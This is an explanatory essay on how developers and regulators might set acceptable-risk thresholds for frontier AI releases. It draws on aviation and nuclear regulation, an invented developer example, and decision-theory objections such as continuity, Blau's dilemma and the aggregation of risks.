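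The answer can also depend on who weighs the benefits against the risks. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or company heads to decide whether to deploy transformative AI, and think such people seem unusually willing to risk extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

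### Refusing to name a price

Some people deny that extinction can be given a monetary value, because nobody would be left to compensate and every later generation would be lost. If L is infinite for these reasons, any option that adds risk has a net value of minus infinity, so the developer is again ranking options by risk alone and rejecting nearly all of them. Growiec and Prettner get a similar infinity when they give future years the same weight as the present, because a future in which humans never die out then has infinite value.

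Economists often answer that a developer can't avoid putting a price on the catastrophe. A developer that sells to vetted customers when it could shelve the model acts as if the catastrophe would cost less than $6,000bn. This doesn't show that the developer had a good reason to set the cost so low, but it gives critics a specific figure to dispute.

Another objection is that some options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose a regulator can't decide between guarded release and release to vetted customers. If the two were equally good, adding $100m a year to the benefits of guarded release would make it the better option. If the regulator still can't decide after that improvement, the two weren't equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Its critics reply that the regulator may not know which option is better.

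Either way, the break-even losses can narrow the choice. Suppose the regulator can say only that L is between $1,000bn and $5,000bn. Throughout that range, guarded release beats unrestricted release, and release to vetted customers beats shelving the model. The regulator can therefore reject unrestricted release and shelving without settling on a value for L. It then needs some other reason to choose between guarded release and release to vetted customers, and might take the safer one.

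### How the price differs from a threshold

Putting any price L on the catastrophe implies a limit on risk, because an option is better than no deployment only if its marginal risk is less than its benefits divided by L. If L is $1,000bn, the limit on marginal risk is 0.30 percentage points a year for release to vetted customers and 0.80 for guarded release, which has larger benefits.

A fixed marginal threshold of 0.10 points would apply the same limit to both options and rule out guarded release, the best option at this price. To get that limit from a price, the developer would have to value the catastrophe at $3,000bn when judging the vetted-customers option and at $8,000bn when judging guarded release.

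The price implies a limit on risk that changes with the benefits, so it differs from a threshold. It is still an acceptance criterion, and a developer that uses one has taken a position on how much risk is acceptable.

With a constant price on catastrophe, the limit on acceptable risk can rise very high. At a price of $1,000bn, a product worth $200bn a year could add 20 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe. Jones's model avoids this when utility is sharply curved. If the curvature parameter γ is 3 and AI doesn't lengthen lives, the tolerable risk is 1.9% for 10% growth and only 2.6% for infinite consumption, so a planner with those values would behave almost as if there were a fixed threshold.

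The moving limit is also harder for outsiders to enforce, because a regulator would have to check the forecast of benefits as well as the estimate of risk. If the developer forecasts that guarded release will bring $16bn a year instead of $8bn, the risk that the release is allowed to add doubles to 1.6 percentage points.

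## How a threshold of acceptable risk is built and applied

A risk threshold fixes the limit in advance, so a developer can't loosen it by forecasting larger benefits. In its basic form, it caps one probability:

P(harm of severity S or worse within period T) ≤ p

For example, a government might require that the yearly chance of a model contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 or more people not exceed 0.1%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed such limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries. It found that regulators who set limits on deaths use several pairs of death toll (S) and probability (p) more often than a single pair, so that larger death tolls can have lower permitted probabilities. With only one pair, an attack that could kill ten million people would face the same limit as one that could kill 1,000.

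### What the limit covers

Whoever writes the threshold has to say which harms it covers. It can limit deaths or economic losses directly, or it can cap the probability of an event that might lead to them, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. The probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the harm that would follow, but a tolerable probability is harder to set because the group might go on to kill nobody or millions.

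The right number also depends on how many kinds of accident the limit covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic releases and blast waves. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed hardly changed, but a launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the other two now passes, when before it would have failed the debris limit.

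A limit also needs to specify whether it applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. If it allows each model to add 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, a company with ten models can add one point. If it applies to each company, twenty companies can add two points between them. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an AI governance group at Oxford University, points out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies collectively, although scholars mostly discuss each company's own procedures. A limit on the whole industry would cap the total, but someone would have to divide it among competitors.

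Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a year might suit AI companies' planning, but a terrorist group could need several years to build a weapon with a model's help, and a one-year limit would miss that. Yearly averages can also hide short periods of high risk. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, tells operators not to change how often they do something dangerous just to lower the yearly figure.

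Whoever sets the threshold must also decide which effects to attribute to the model. They might count deaths from an attack that the model helped to plan, but leave out harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the risk that a model adds (its marginal risk) rather than the total risk. They would state this limit in percentage points rather than as a percentage increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

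### A limit of 0.10 points in the example

In the invented example, a marginal limit of 0.10 percentage points a year leaves only two options, release to vetted customers or no deployment. The developer can then choose between them by their benefits, and it picks release to vetted customers, which brings in $3bn a year.

The three methods therefore each select a different option from the same figures. Ranking by risk alone selects the no-deployment option, weighing benefits at a price of $1,000bn selects guarded release, and applying the threshold and then comparing benefits selects vetted customers.

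An option that fails the threshold may pass once the developer adds safeguards. Suppose a new filter would halve the risk added by guarded release, from 0.20 to 0.10 points, and cost $1.5bn a year. Guarded release would then pass and still yield $6.5bn, $3.5bn more than the vetted customers bring in. The developer has a strong incentive to build the filter, and the regulator doesn't need to know in advance which safeguard will work. Koessler and colleagues count this as an advantage of risk thresholds over rules that prescribe particular measures.

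The developer also has a $3.5bn incentive to conclude that the filter halves the risk when it only cuts risk by a third. Once guarded release is at 0.10 points, the threshold gives the developer no reason to make it safer, even if another safeguard would cost almost nothing.

### Levels in aviation and nuclear power

The best-known figure comes from aviation. Under American guidance from 1988, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the reasoning began with the accident record. Assuming that aircraft systems caused 10% of accidents, they caused about four per 10 million flight-hours. The objective was fewer than one per 10 million. Dividing that target equally among an assumed 100 failures that could each cause a fatal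 accident on a large aircraft gives a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each failure.

So the number is an existing accident rate, improved by a factor of four and divided by a guessed round number. US regulations also express the standard in words. The Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to happen during the operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. This definition roughly agrees with the number. If all the aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours between them, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour has about a one-in-ten chance of ever happening.

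American regulators don't require a probability where nobody can calculate one. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the voluntary guidance that replaced the 1988 document, exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the general failure requirements because evacuations happen in too many different ways. The FAA instead requires specific design features or demonstrations of reliability.

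British nuclear regulation has two levels for each kind of risk. ONR gives these figures:

| Risk | Unacceptable above, per year | Broadly acceptable below, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

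The first two rows protect individuals, and the third protects society from disasters. An AI threshold could do either, with very different results. Suppose the catastrophe in the example would kill one person in a thousand, or about eight million people worldwide. A release that adds 0.10 points to its yearly probability adds one in a million to each person's yearly risk of death, which the regulator considers broadly acceptable. But the same release adds a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a disaster with far more than 100 deaths, which is a hundred times the level at which a nuclear site's risk becomes unacceptable. This comparison suggests that the 0.10-point limit is lenient, although the levels for a nuclear site don't transfer directly to a worldwide product.

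Regulators disagree widely about how much risk of disaster is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The higher limit is Britain's for the transport of dangerous substances, and the lower is Switzerland's for fixed installations and tunnels.

### ALARP in steps

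British nuclear regulation combines thresholds with comparison by applying ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to risks between its two levels. The legal duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to reduce risks to their staff and everyone else "so far as is reasonably practicable".

The operator estimates the risk. If it is above the upper level, the operator must reduce it whatever the cost. If it is below the lower level, inspectors check that the estimate is credible and ask for no further improvements. If it is between the two levels, the operator must adopt every further safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

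Suppose a regulator sets an upper level of 0.30 points and a lower level of 0.01 for the invented developer, values the catastrophe at $1,000bn, and calls a cost grossly disproportionate when it is more than three times the benefit. Unrestricted release, at 0.80 points, exceeds the upper level and is prohibited. Guarded release, at 0.20, falls between the levels. The new filter costs $1.5bn a year and removes 0.10 points, worth $1bn. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP requires it because the cost is only 1.5 times the benefit. Restricting sales to vetted customers would then remove another 0.05 points, worth $0.5bn, but would sacrifice $3.5bn in benefits. That is seven times the gain, so the developer can refuse to restrict sales and release the guarded model with its new filter.

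The comparison still requires putting a monetary value on the catastrophe. If the regulator valued it at $5,000bn, the last 0.05-percentage-point reduction in risk would be worth $2.5bn, and the developer would have to restrict sales to vetted customers. Critics also complain that "grossly disproportionate" is vague and that ALARP discourages innovation. ALARP's main advantage over a single limit is that a company just below the upper level must keep looking for improvements.

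The upper level is less rigid in practice than the first step implies. ONR expects plants to meet it, but old ones sometimes don't. Such a plant may keep running only if its operator shows that it can't practicably reduce the risk further in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce it later. Otherwise, inspectors consider shutting the plant down. ONR says its numerical framework has no legal status of its own, and the fundamental legal requirement is still ALARP.

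### GAMAB: at least as safe as the existing system

French railways use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"). It requires a new system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one, so no one has to choose a number for acceptable risk. Because the rule applies to overall safety, a new signalling system could make one kind of accident slightly more likely if it reduced others by at least as much.

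GAMAB compares a new system with the old one, and it also works as a threshold because the new system fails if it is riskier. Like the argument that compares driverless cars with human drivers, it works only if the old system was acceptable. For a railway that has carried passengers for decades, most people would agree that it was, and the accident record shows roughly how safe it was.

GAMAB is harder to apply to frontier AI. If a rival already sells a model that adds 0.20 points of risk, guarded release, which also adds 0.20, would just pass. But perhaps nobody ever judged the rival's model acceptable. A new train also usually replaces an old one, whereas the developer's model would add its 0.20 points to the rival's. Ziosi and colleagues liken GAMAB to AI developers' growing use of marginal risk, and warn that shifting baselines could let the total risk rise unnoticed.

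### Where the number can come from

One way to set a threshold is to study past behaviour. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates and benefits of activities such as driving, flying and hunting. He inferred that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. By this standard, the limit on the risk of a worldwide AI catastrophe would need to be strict, because few of the victims would have chosen that risk. But Starr had to assume that people accept the risks they live with, and Fischhoff's examples of drivers and householders give reason to doubt this.

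Regulators more often copy a threshold. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year, and Koessler and colleagues think that most simply reviewed and adopted figures from other industries or countries.

Few regulators have derived a limit from a systematic cost-benefit analysis, though shipping regulators came close. They used company revenue as the measure of economic benefit, calculated aviation's revenue for each death it causes, and applied that ratio to ships. This method would work poorly for AI if much of AI's value comes from scientific discoveries that never appear in a company's revenue.

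A government can also ask the public how much risk is acceptable. The British nuclear levels go back to a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who wrote the inquiry's report, recommended in 1986 that the workplace safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and the Health and Safety Executive (1988) did so. Caputo and colleagues want the public, through deliberation, and governments to decide how much AI risk is acceptable. They suggest surveys of the people affected as one place to start.

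Experts on AI policy have no clear favourite among these sources. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Expert opinion, thresholds from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6 as ways to set a risk threshold, while people's everyday behaviour scored −0.02. Respondents held stronger views on who should set thresholds. They opposed companies doing so alone (−1.43) and favoured panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). These scores are about how to choose a threshold, so they don't show how much risk from AI the experts or the public would tolerate.

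### For and against risk thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues think AI companies should start experimenting with risk thresholds. A threshold concerns the harm itself, so a company can apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Without one, a company might spend heavily on the smaller danger. They concede that a company could also avoid this mistake by estimating both risks and spending accordingly, so consistency alone doesn't require a threshold. Their better argument is that a company that has already built a model has strong incentives to decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes that harder.

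The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare or unprecedented. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might misuse them. Bad estimates are especially dangerous when a product launch depends on them, because a company can choose assumptions that favor launching and present the result as science. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different parts of a risk. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much the model helps someone acquire the pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it.

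Critics also say that the makers of a general-purpose technology, like those of electricity, can't foresee or answer for every use. Koessler and colleagues reply that the threshold can be limited to some effects, such as single events that cause large-scale harm. Another complaint is that no one can agree on the value of a life or of future generations. They reply that every release already involves such judgments, much as the economists say that a developer can't avoid pricing a catastrophe. This reply doesn't show that people will agree on a number.

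### Capability thresholds as stand-ins

Because of these difficulties, most frontier developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. A company can much more reliably test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen than estimate how many people would die as a result. Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to help set the capability threshold, and then relying mainly on the capability threshold.

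Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a competent group tries to start a pandemic with the help of the developer's model. If the model raises the group's chance of success by two percentage points, it adds 5% of two points, or 0.10 points, to the yearly probability of catastrophe. If 0.10 points is the most the developer accepts, it can set its capability threshold at a two-point increase in the chance of success. A more capable model that raises the chance by ten points would add 0.50 points without safeguards. Safeguards would have to stop the group at least 80% of the time to bring this down to 0.10.

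The developer would then need a test for the two-point level, perhaps a study of how well people do laboratory tasks with and without the model. It would also have to keep the assumed yearly chance of an attempt up to date. If that chance rose to 10%, the capability threshold would have to fall to one point, even though the model hadn't changed.

Companies seldom worked this way when Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024. They mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it. Without a risk estimate, a company also can't tell whether the threshold is strict enough. Ziosi and colleagues found much the same weakness in 2026.

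Capability tests also don't predict harms such as discrimination well, since these depend heavily on how people use a model. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Deepika Raman, have proposed thresholds that also cover discrimination, toxicity, deception and socioeconomic harms. However, Ziosi and colleagues note that other scholars doubt such harms fit the language of risk management.

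Caputo and colleagues would use numbers where the evidence allows, scenarios where it doesn't, and capability thresholds only as a last resort. They consider cybersecurity the most promising field for numbers, because organisations already report attacks and minor AI-enabled attacks will probably come before major ones. They would sort models into tiers, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", with a safety margin for measurement errors. In one illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. Each tier would have its own safeguards, decided in advance. A company could choose the cheapest combination of safeguards that brought its model into an acceptable tier, or a regulator could make some compulsory, such as protection against theft of the model's weights.

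### How binding the limit should be

Koessler and colleagues advise that, until risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions about releases and capability thresholds but not determine them. A company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, and either might have the power to veto the release. The company might also have to commission further tests by outsiders.

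The surveyed experts largely agreed that companies should examine a system further before deploying it if it exceeds a risk threshold. That statement scored 1.49, one of the highest results in the survey. A strict rule against deploying such a system averaged 0.00. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of risk estimates. They also caution that they never asked whether thresholds are appropriate at all, so their questions may have implied that thresholds are appropriate. The statement that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds scored 0.70 among experts outside the private sector, but −0.08 among those within it.

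A threshold that allows exceptions can still constrain a company. ONR allows some plants to run above its upper level, but the operator has to justify this to inspectors who can close the plant. An AI company that makes an exception to a threshold it set itself faces no such check unless a regulator or other outsider can stop the release.

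## Objections to thresholds in decision theory and ethics

Some decision theorists and moral philosophers argue that a threshold on probability leads to choices that are hard to defend. Their objections would remain even if every risk estimate were perfect and an outside inspector enforced every limit.

### The jump at the line

Suppose the invented developer must keep its marginal risk at or below 0.10 percentage points a year, and picks the permitted option with the largest benefits. It can deploy a version of its model that adds 0.0999 points of risk and has benefits of $3bn a year. It can't deploy another version that adds 0.1001 points, even if that version would have benefits of $300bn a year, perhaps because it can design new drugs. The developer therefore gives up $297bn a year to avoid an extra risk of two in a million per year, as if the catastrophe would cost about $150,000 trillion,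 more than a thousand times what the world produces in a year. Below the threshold, the same developer would accept an increase in risk from 0.05 to 0.0999 points for one extra dollar, which prices the catastrophe at about $2,000.

The objection's premise is that a large enough benefit can outweigh a sufficiently small increase in risk. If so, a threshold can't be a correct account of which option is better, because it allows no benefit to outweigh an increase that crosses it, however small.

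Expected utility theory has a similar premise among its axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes this as the orthodox theory of decisions under uncertainty outside ethics. It gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and ranks options by their probability-weighted averages. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if they were following this procedure. The relevant axiom is continuity. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, there must be probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

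pA + (1 − p)C is better than B, and B is better than qA + (1 − q)C,

where pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Let A be a gain of $100, B no change and C death. Continuity then implies that some tiny chance of death is worth running for $100. This sounds monstrous, but people drive across town for smaller discounts.

A threshold breaks the continuity axiom. Suppose a release earns $8bn and adds exactly 0.10 points of risk, the most the threshold allows. The developer prefers the release to no deployment, because it passes and makes money, and prefers no deployment to a certain catastrophe. Continuity requires that the developer still prefer the release to no deployment if a small enough chance of catastrophe is added to it. But any added chance, even one in a trillion, pushes the release over the limit.

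A defender of thresholds can reject the continuity axiom. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* proposes a formal decision theory for severe environmental harms in which some considerations take strict priority over others, so reasoning can be precise without continuity. But strict priority for avoiding catastrophe would forbid every option that adds any risk of it. A threshold avoids that result only by allowing small risks, and then someone has to justify where the threshold is set.

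Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, considers this problem for personal morality. He asks why going to a football game should be fine for a person who thinks there is a 27% chance that it would break a promise, but forbidden at 28%. His answer relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of goodness and more likely to reach at least one.

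Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house during the game. Keeping a promise is the best outcome and breaking one is the worst. If you made no promise, the game is better than painting because it's more fun. When the chance that you promised is 50%, painting gives equal chances of the best and third-best outcomes, while the game gives equal chances of the second-best and the worst. Painting dominates because it is at least as likely as the game to do at least as well as any given outcome. At 49%, painting no longer dominates, because the game has a 51% chance of an outcome that is second-best or better and painting has only a 49% chance. The 50% threshold follows from this reasoning, so it isn't arbitrary.

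A 50% threshold is no use for catastrophes, and Tarsney concedes that it seems too lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person. He notes that the threshold can fall close to zero when people are also very uncertain about other things that matter. But in that case the threshold is higher when caution means giving up more, so it works like a limit that varies because it is set by weighing benefits against risks.

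### When a free test makes the decider worse off

Engineers and economists use chance-constrained programming to find the plan with the best expected result among those that keep the chance of failure within a set limit. For example, a water company might look for the cheapest reservoir that has at most a 1% chance of running dry. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example of this method in which free information has a negative value, and perfect information is worth even less than a partial sample.

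The same thing can happen to an AI developer. Suppose a release would earn $8bn and the limit is a 5% chance of catastrophe. The best estimate is 4%, so the developer may go ahead. Someone then offers it a free test that is equally likely to put the risk at 8% or 0%. If the result is 8%, the developer can't release. Taking the test therefore cuts its expected earnings from $8bn to $4bn, so the test is worth −$4bn to it.

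Blau's ordering appears with a weaker test. If the test shows a 10% risk of catastrophe one time in a hundred, and about 3.9% otherwise, it costs the developer $80m on average. A perfect forecast would reveal a coming catastrophe 4% of the time and cost $320m on average. Someone who maximises expected value never loses on average from free evidence, because they can always ignore it. A developer under a probability limit can't ignore a test that has shown 8%.

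The defender replies that the test looked harmful only because the calculation counted earnings and left out the harm from a catastrophe. Without the test, the developer releases the model at a 4% risk of catastrophe, whereas with it the developer releases only when the risk is zero. The developer gives up $4bn in expected earnings to remove that 4% risk, which is a good trade if a catastrophe would cost more than $100bn.

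This answer is right about the example, but it judges the test by assigning a value to the catastrophe. Specialists had a similar argument about Blau's result. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* criticizes Blau for only sketching the wider objections he draws from it. In 1985 Jagannathan tried to restore the normal value of information by giving the decision-maker a utility function. LaValle, in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, replied that this replaces the original problem with a different one, and so doesn't refute Blau. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used a numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information under such limits. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* judges the whole method seriously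 deficient for modelling decisions.

For AI, the incentives matter more than the puzzle. A company whose model has a 4% risk has a financial reason to refuse the test. A company whose model has a 6% risk has a reason to take a test that will show either 12% or 0%, because it can't release the model otherwise. Left to themselves, companies would therefore investigate models that fail the threshold and stop investigating those that pass.

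A regulator could remove this incentive by applying the limit to the developer's whole plan. The plan "run the test and release the model whatever the result" has a 4% risk, so it passes, and the test result can't block the release. But half the time the developer would be releasing a model that it knew had an 8% risk, and the public would be unlikely to accept the excuse that the risk had looked smaller before the test.

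### Acts that pass alone and fail together

Making toast carries a tiny risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If people had a right not to be exposed to any risk at all, making toast would violate it. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* uses this example to explain the appeal of a narrower right, which covers only risks above a threshold.

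But small risks add up. If ten independent AI releases each just pass a 0.1% limit, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1.0%.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used this kind of case to argue against absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. The dispute is relevant to AI because work on intolerable risks and "red lines" draws on the ethics of absolute constraints, as well as on humanitarian law and arms control, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

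In their example, as Tarsney presents it, two skiers are heading down a mountain, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. You believe that you ought to shoot a deliberate killer and must never shoot someone who is endangering others by accident, but you aren't sure which kind these skiers are. Suppose your threshold for the risk of shooting an innocent skier is 5%, and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. Then you ought to shoot each skier. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.8%, which is above the threshold, so you must not shoot both. This conflicts with the plausible principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both.

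*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) extends the argument to every theory on which one kind of reason always outweighs another, however much of the other there is. Such a theory has three ways to handle an act that might be of the forbidden kind. It can forbid the act at any probability above zero, but nearly any act might break some forgotten promise, so almost everything would be forbidden. It can forbid the act only when the probability reaches 100%, which would rule out almost nothing. Or it can set a threshold somewhere between, and then it can permit each of two acts, whether or not the person does the other, yet forbid doing both.

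Huemer's "whether or not" matters because some acts interfere with each other. A bomb-disposal expert might defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. That is not paradoxical, because cutting one wire changes what cutting the other will do. The skiers' case is different because shooting one skier does not make the other more likely to be innocent.

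Huemer uses criminal trials to argue against the obvious repair, which is to put the limit on the whole sequence of acts. Suppose the threshold for punishing an innocent person is 5%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below one in 20,000, a thousandth of that threshold. Over a million convictions at just under that risk, they would still punish about 50 innocent people, so a limit on the sequence would forbid the whole system. Applying the limit to each juror separately is also odd, because a juror who had earlier convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need stronger evidence in the next trial than a first-time juror.

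This argument is strong for jurors but weaker for companies. Tarsney also finds it implausible that someone could use up a lifetime "moral risk budget". But governments routinely set budgets for companies' pollution and fishing fleets' catch. These budgets are meant to keep the total down, so the last boat to reach the fishing grounds may have to turn back even if its catch would be no more wrong than the others'.

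Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend the threshold in another way in a 2008 reply to Jackson and Smith, which Tarsney cites. They base the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object if his own chance of being innocent is too high, but he cannot object to the risk to the other skier. If every individual's risk is below the threshold, shooting both is permissible and the conflict disappears.

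Huemer has a counterexample to thresholds of this kind. Suppose no one may impose more than a 10% risk of wrongful death on any individual. A soldier can end a war in two ways, either of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, along with the million civilians inside. The threshold forbids the shooting, because the man's risk is over 10%, but allows the destruction of a city, because each civilian's risk is exactly 10%. This helps explain why British nuclear regulators limit large accidents as well as the risk to each person.

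The individualist reply has a further problem with AI catastrophes. It works for the skiers because the two shots endanger different people, but Huemer points out that it fails when several acts endanger the same person. Ten releases of powerful AI models could all endanger everyone. If the catastrophe would kill everybody, each person's risk also rises from 0.1% to about 1.0% over the ten releases, and each person can object to that.

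Tarsney's solution is to judge each choice separately and give a combination of acts no moral status beyond that of its parts. If the marksman may shoot each skier, he may shoot both, even with one bullet. But if his only options are to shoot both with one bullet or spare both, he faces a single choice with a 7.8% risk, and he must not shoot. So he may fire a bullet through both skiers only if he could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive. A company could take advantage of this rule by dividing one risky product into ten smaller releases and asking for approval of each.

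Tarsney accepts the oddity because he thinks absolutists have no better option. If one person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people, then a thousand people acting separately may each do the same, although somebody innocent will almost certainly die. It's hard to see why one person couldn't take all thousand risks herself, or press a single button that took them all at once. A few more such steps lead to killing ten named innocents to save 10,000 people, which absolutists say is always wrong.

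Huemer concludes that we should give every reason a finite weight. If a violation that is certain to happen has weight W, then a violation with probability p has weight p × W, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. This is the same as comparing expected values. It removes the sudden change at the threshold and the conflict over the skiers, but it also lets enough money or enjoyment outweigh any risk.

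### Thresholds as advance commitments

The objections so far have treated a threshold as an account of what makes a decision right. A threshold can also be a procedure that people follow because they make better decisions with it than without it. For example, a bank may forbid its loan officers to lend more than four times a borrower's income. The bank knows that some borrowers just above the limit would repay and some below it won't. It keeps the rule because officers who earn commission easily persuade themselves that a particular customer is an exception.

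An AI developer that has already built a model faces the same temptation, so Koessler and colleagues want the limit set beforehand. They add that a threshold helps ensure that somebody acts on the risk estimate, because it ties the estimate to a decision. Without a threshold, a company can estimate the risk and then ignore the estimate.

Outsiders can also compare the estimate with the limit, which is why supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil society campaign, ask for clear, verifiable thresholds. Checking even a clear limit takes work. Koessler and colleagues point out that a regulator has to examine the reasoning behind each estimate and may have to produce its own.

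A shared limit can also help rivals who would all prefer a safer industry. Suppose two identical developers each value avoiding the catastrophe at $2,500bn. As before, each can make the guarded release, with a benefit of $8bn and an added risk of 0.20 points, or sell to vetted customers, with a benefit of $3bn and an added risk of 0.05 points. Both bear the risk that either one creates. The table shows the yearly net value to one developer.

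| Its own choice | Rival sells to vetted customers | Rival makes guarded release |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers | $0.5bn | −$3.25bn |
| Guarded release | $1.75bn | −$2bn |

Each developer does better with the guarded release, whatever its rival does. So both choose it and lose $2bn, although both would have gained $0.5bn by selling only to vetted customers. A marginal limit of 0.10 points on each company would lead both to sell only to vetted customers. Each would still earn $1.25bn more by cheating while the other complied, so somebody must be able to detect and punish cheating. A mutual promise to weigh every release carefully would give them nothing to inspect. Coordination therefore requires a common rule, but the rule need not be a limit on risk. An agreement to sell only to vetted customers would work equally well and be easier to monitor.

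The objection that a threshold treats nearly identical risks differently is much weaker when the threshold serves as a procedure. Any usable rule does this in some cases, and nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe to within two chances in a million. The exact position of the threshold also matters less. A bank could reasonably set its lending limit at three and a half or four and a half times income, so long as it chooses before the customer applies. The real loss comes in cases like the $300bn model that narrowly fails. A regulator could grant an exception, but a developer that could grant its own would again be judging what is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

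Blau's problem becomes more serious because a procedure has to work on people who respond to incentives. A company that may release its model at an estimated risk of 4% will avoid finding out that the true risk is 8%. A regulator can counter this by specifying the tests before the company knows whether its model meets the threshold, and by refusing approval to anyone who skips them. The threshold then depends on a second rule about gathering evidence.

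Risk still accumulates across releases whether the limit is a moral truth or an administrative convenience. Ten releases at 0.1% each produce about a 1.0% chance of catastrophe. To keep the total to 0.1% over an expected ten releases, the regulator has to limit each to about 0.01%, much as aviation regulators divided their target among an assumed 100 failures. An aircraft's designers can list the ways it might fail, but the AI regulator would have to guess how many models companies will release. If companies release twenty instead of ten, the regulator must tighten the limit for the later ones or accept twice the total risk.

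## How the choice of baseline changes a comparison of risks

A regulator who limits the risk that each release adds must choose a baseline for measuring it. If the baseline includes every earlier release, each new one can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing.

The baseline makes no difference to the order of the options, but it matters once someone asks whether an option adds too much.

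### Four baselines for one release

Guarded release has an absolute risk of 0.40% a year. Suppose the yearly risk of the same catastrophe would be 0.05% in a world without modern AI, 0.35% if the developer sold its previous model instead, and 0.40% if a rival's equally dangerous model took the new one's place. The table applies the marginal threshold of 0.10 percentage points to each comparison.

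| Baseline | Yearly risk under the baseline | Marginal risk of guarded release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World without modern AI | 0.05% | 0.35 points | Fails |
| Other developers' models only | 0.20% | 0.20 points | Fails |
| Developer's previous model in its place | 0.35% | 0.05 points | Passes |
| Equally risky rival model in its place | 0.40% | 0 | Passes |

Every row uses the same release and threshold, so a developer allowed to choose its own baseline can pass almost any marginal threshold.

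In the bottom row, the new model replaces the existing one, as a new system does under the GAMAB rule for French railways. If both models are on sale, the new one could add anywhere from nothing to another 0.20 points or more.

Human performance is a different kind of baseline because it measures ability rather than risk. A test might show that a model finds software flaws more often than professional hackers do, but someone still has to estimate how many extra attacks would follow. The result also depends on which humans took the test, how long they had and what tools they could use. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that human baselines need to be more rigorous and transparent for such comparisons to be meaningful.

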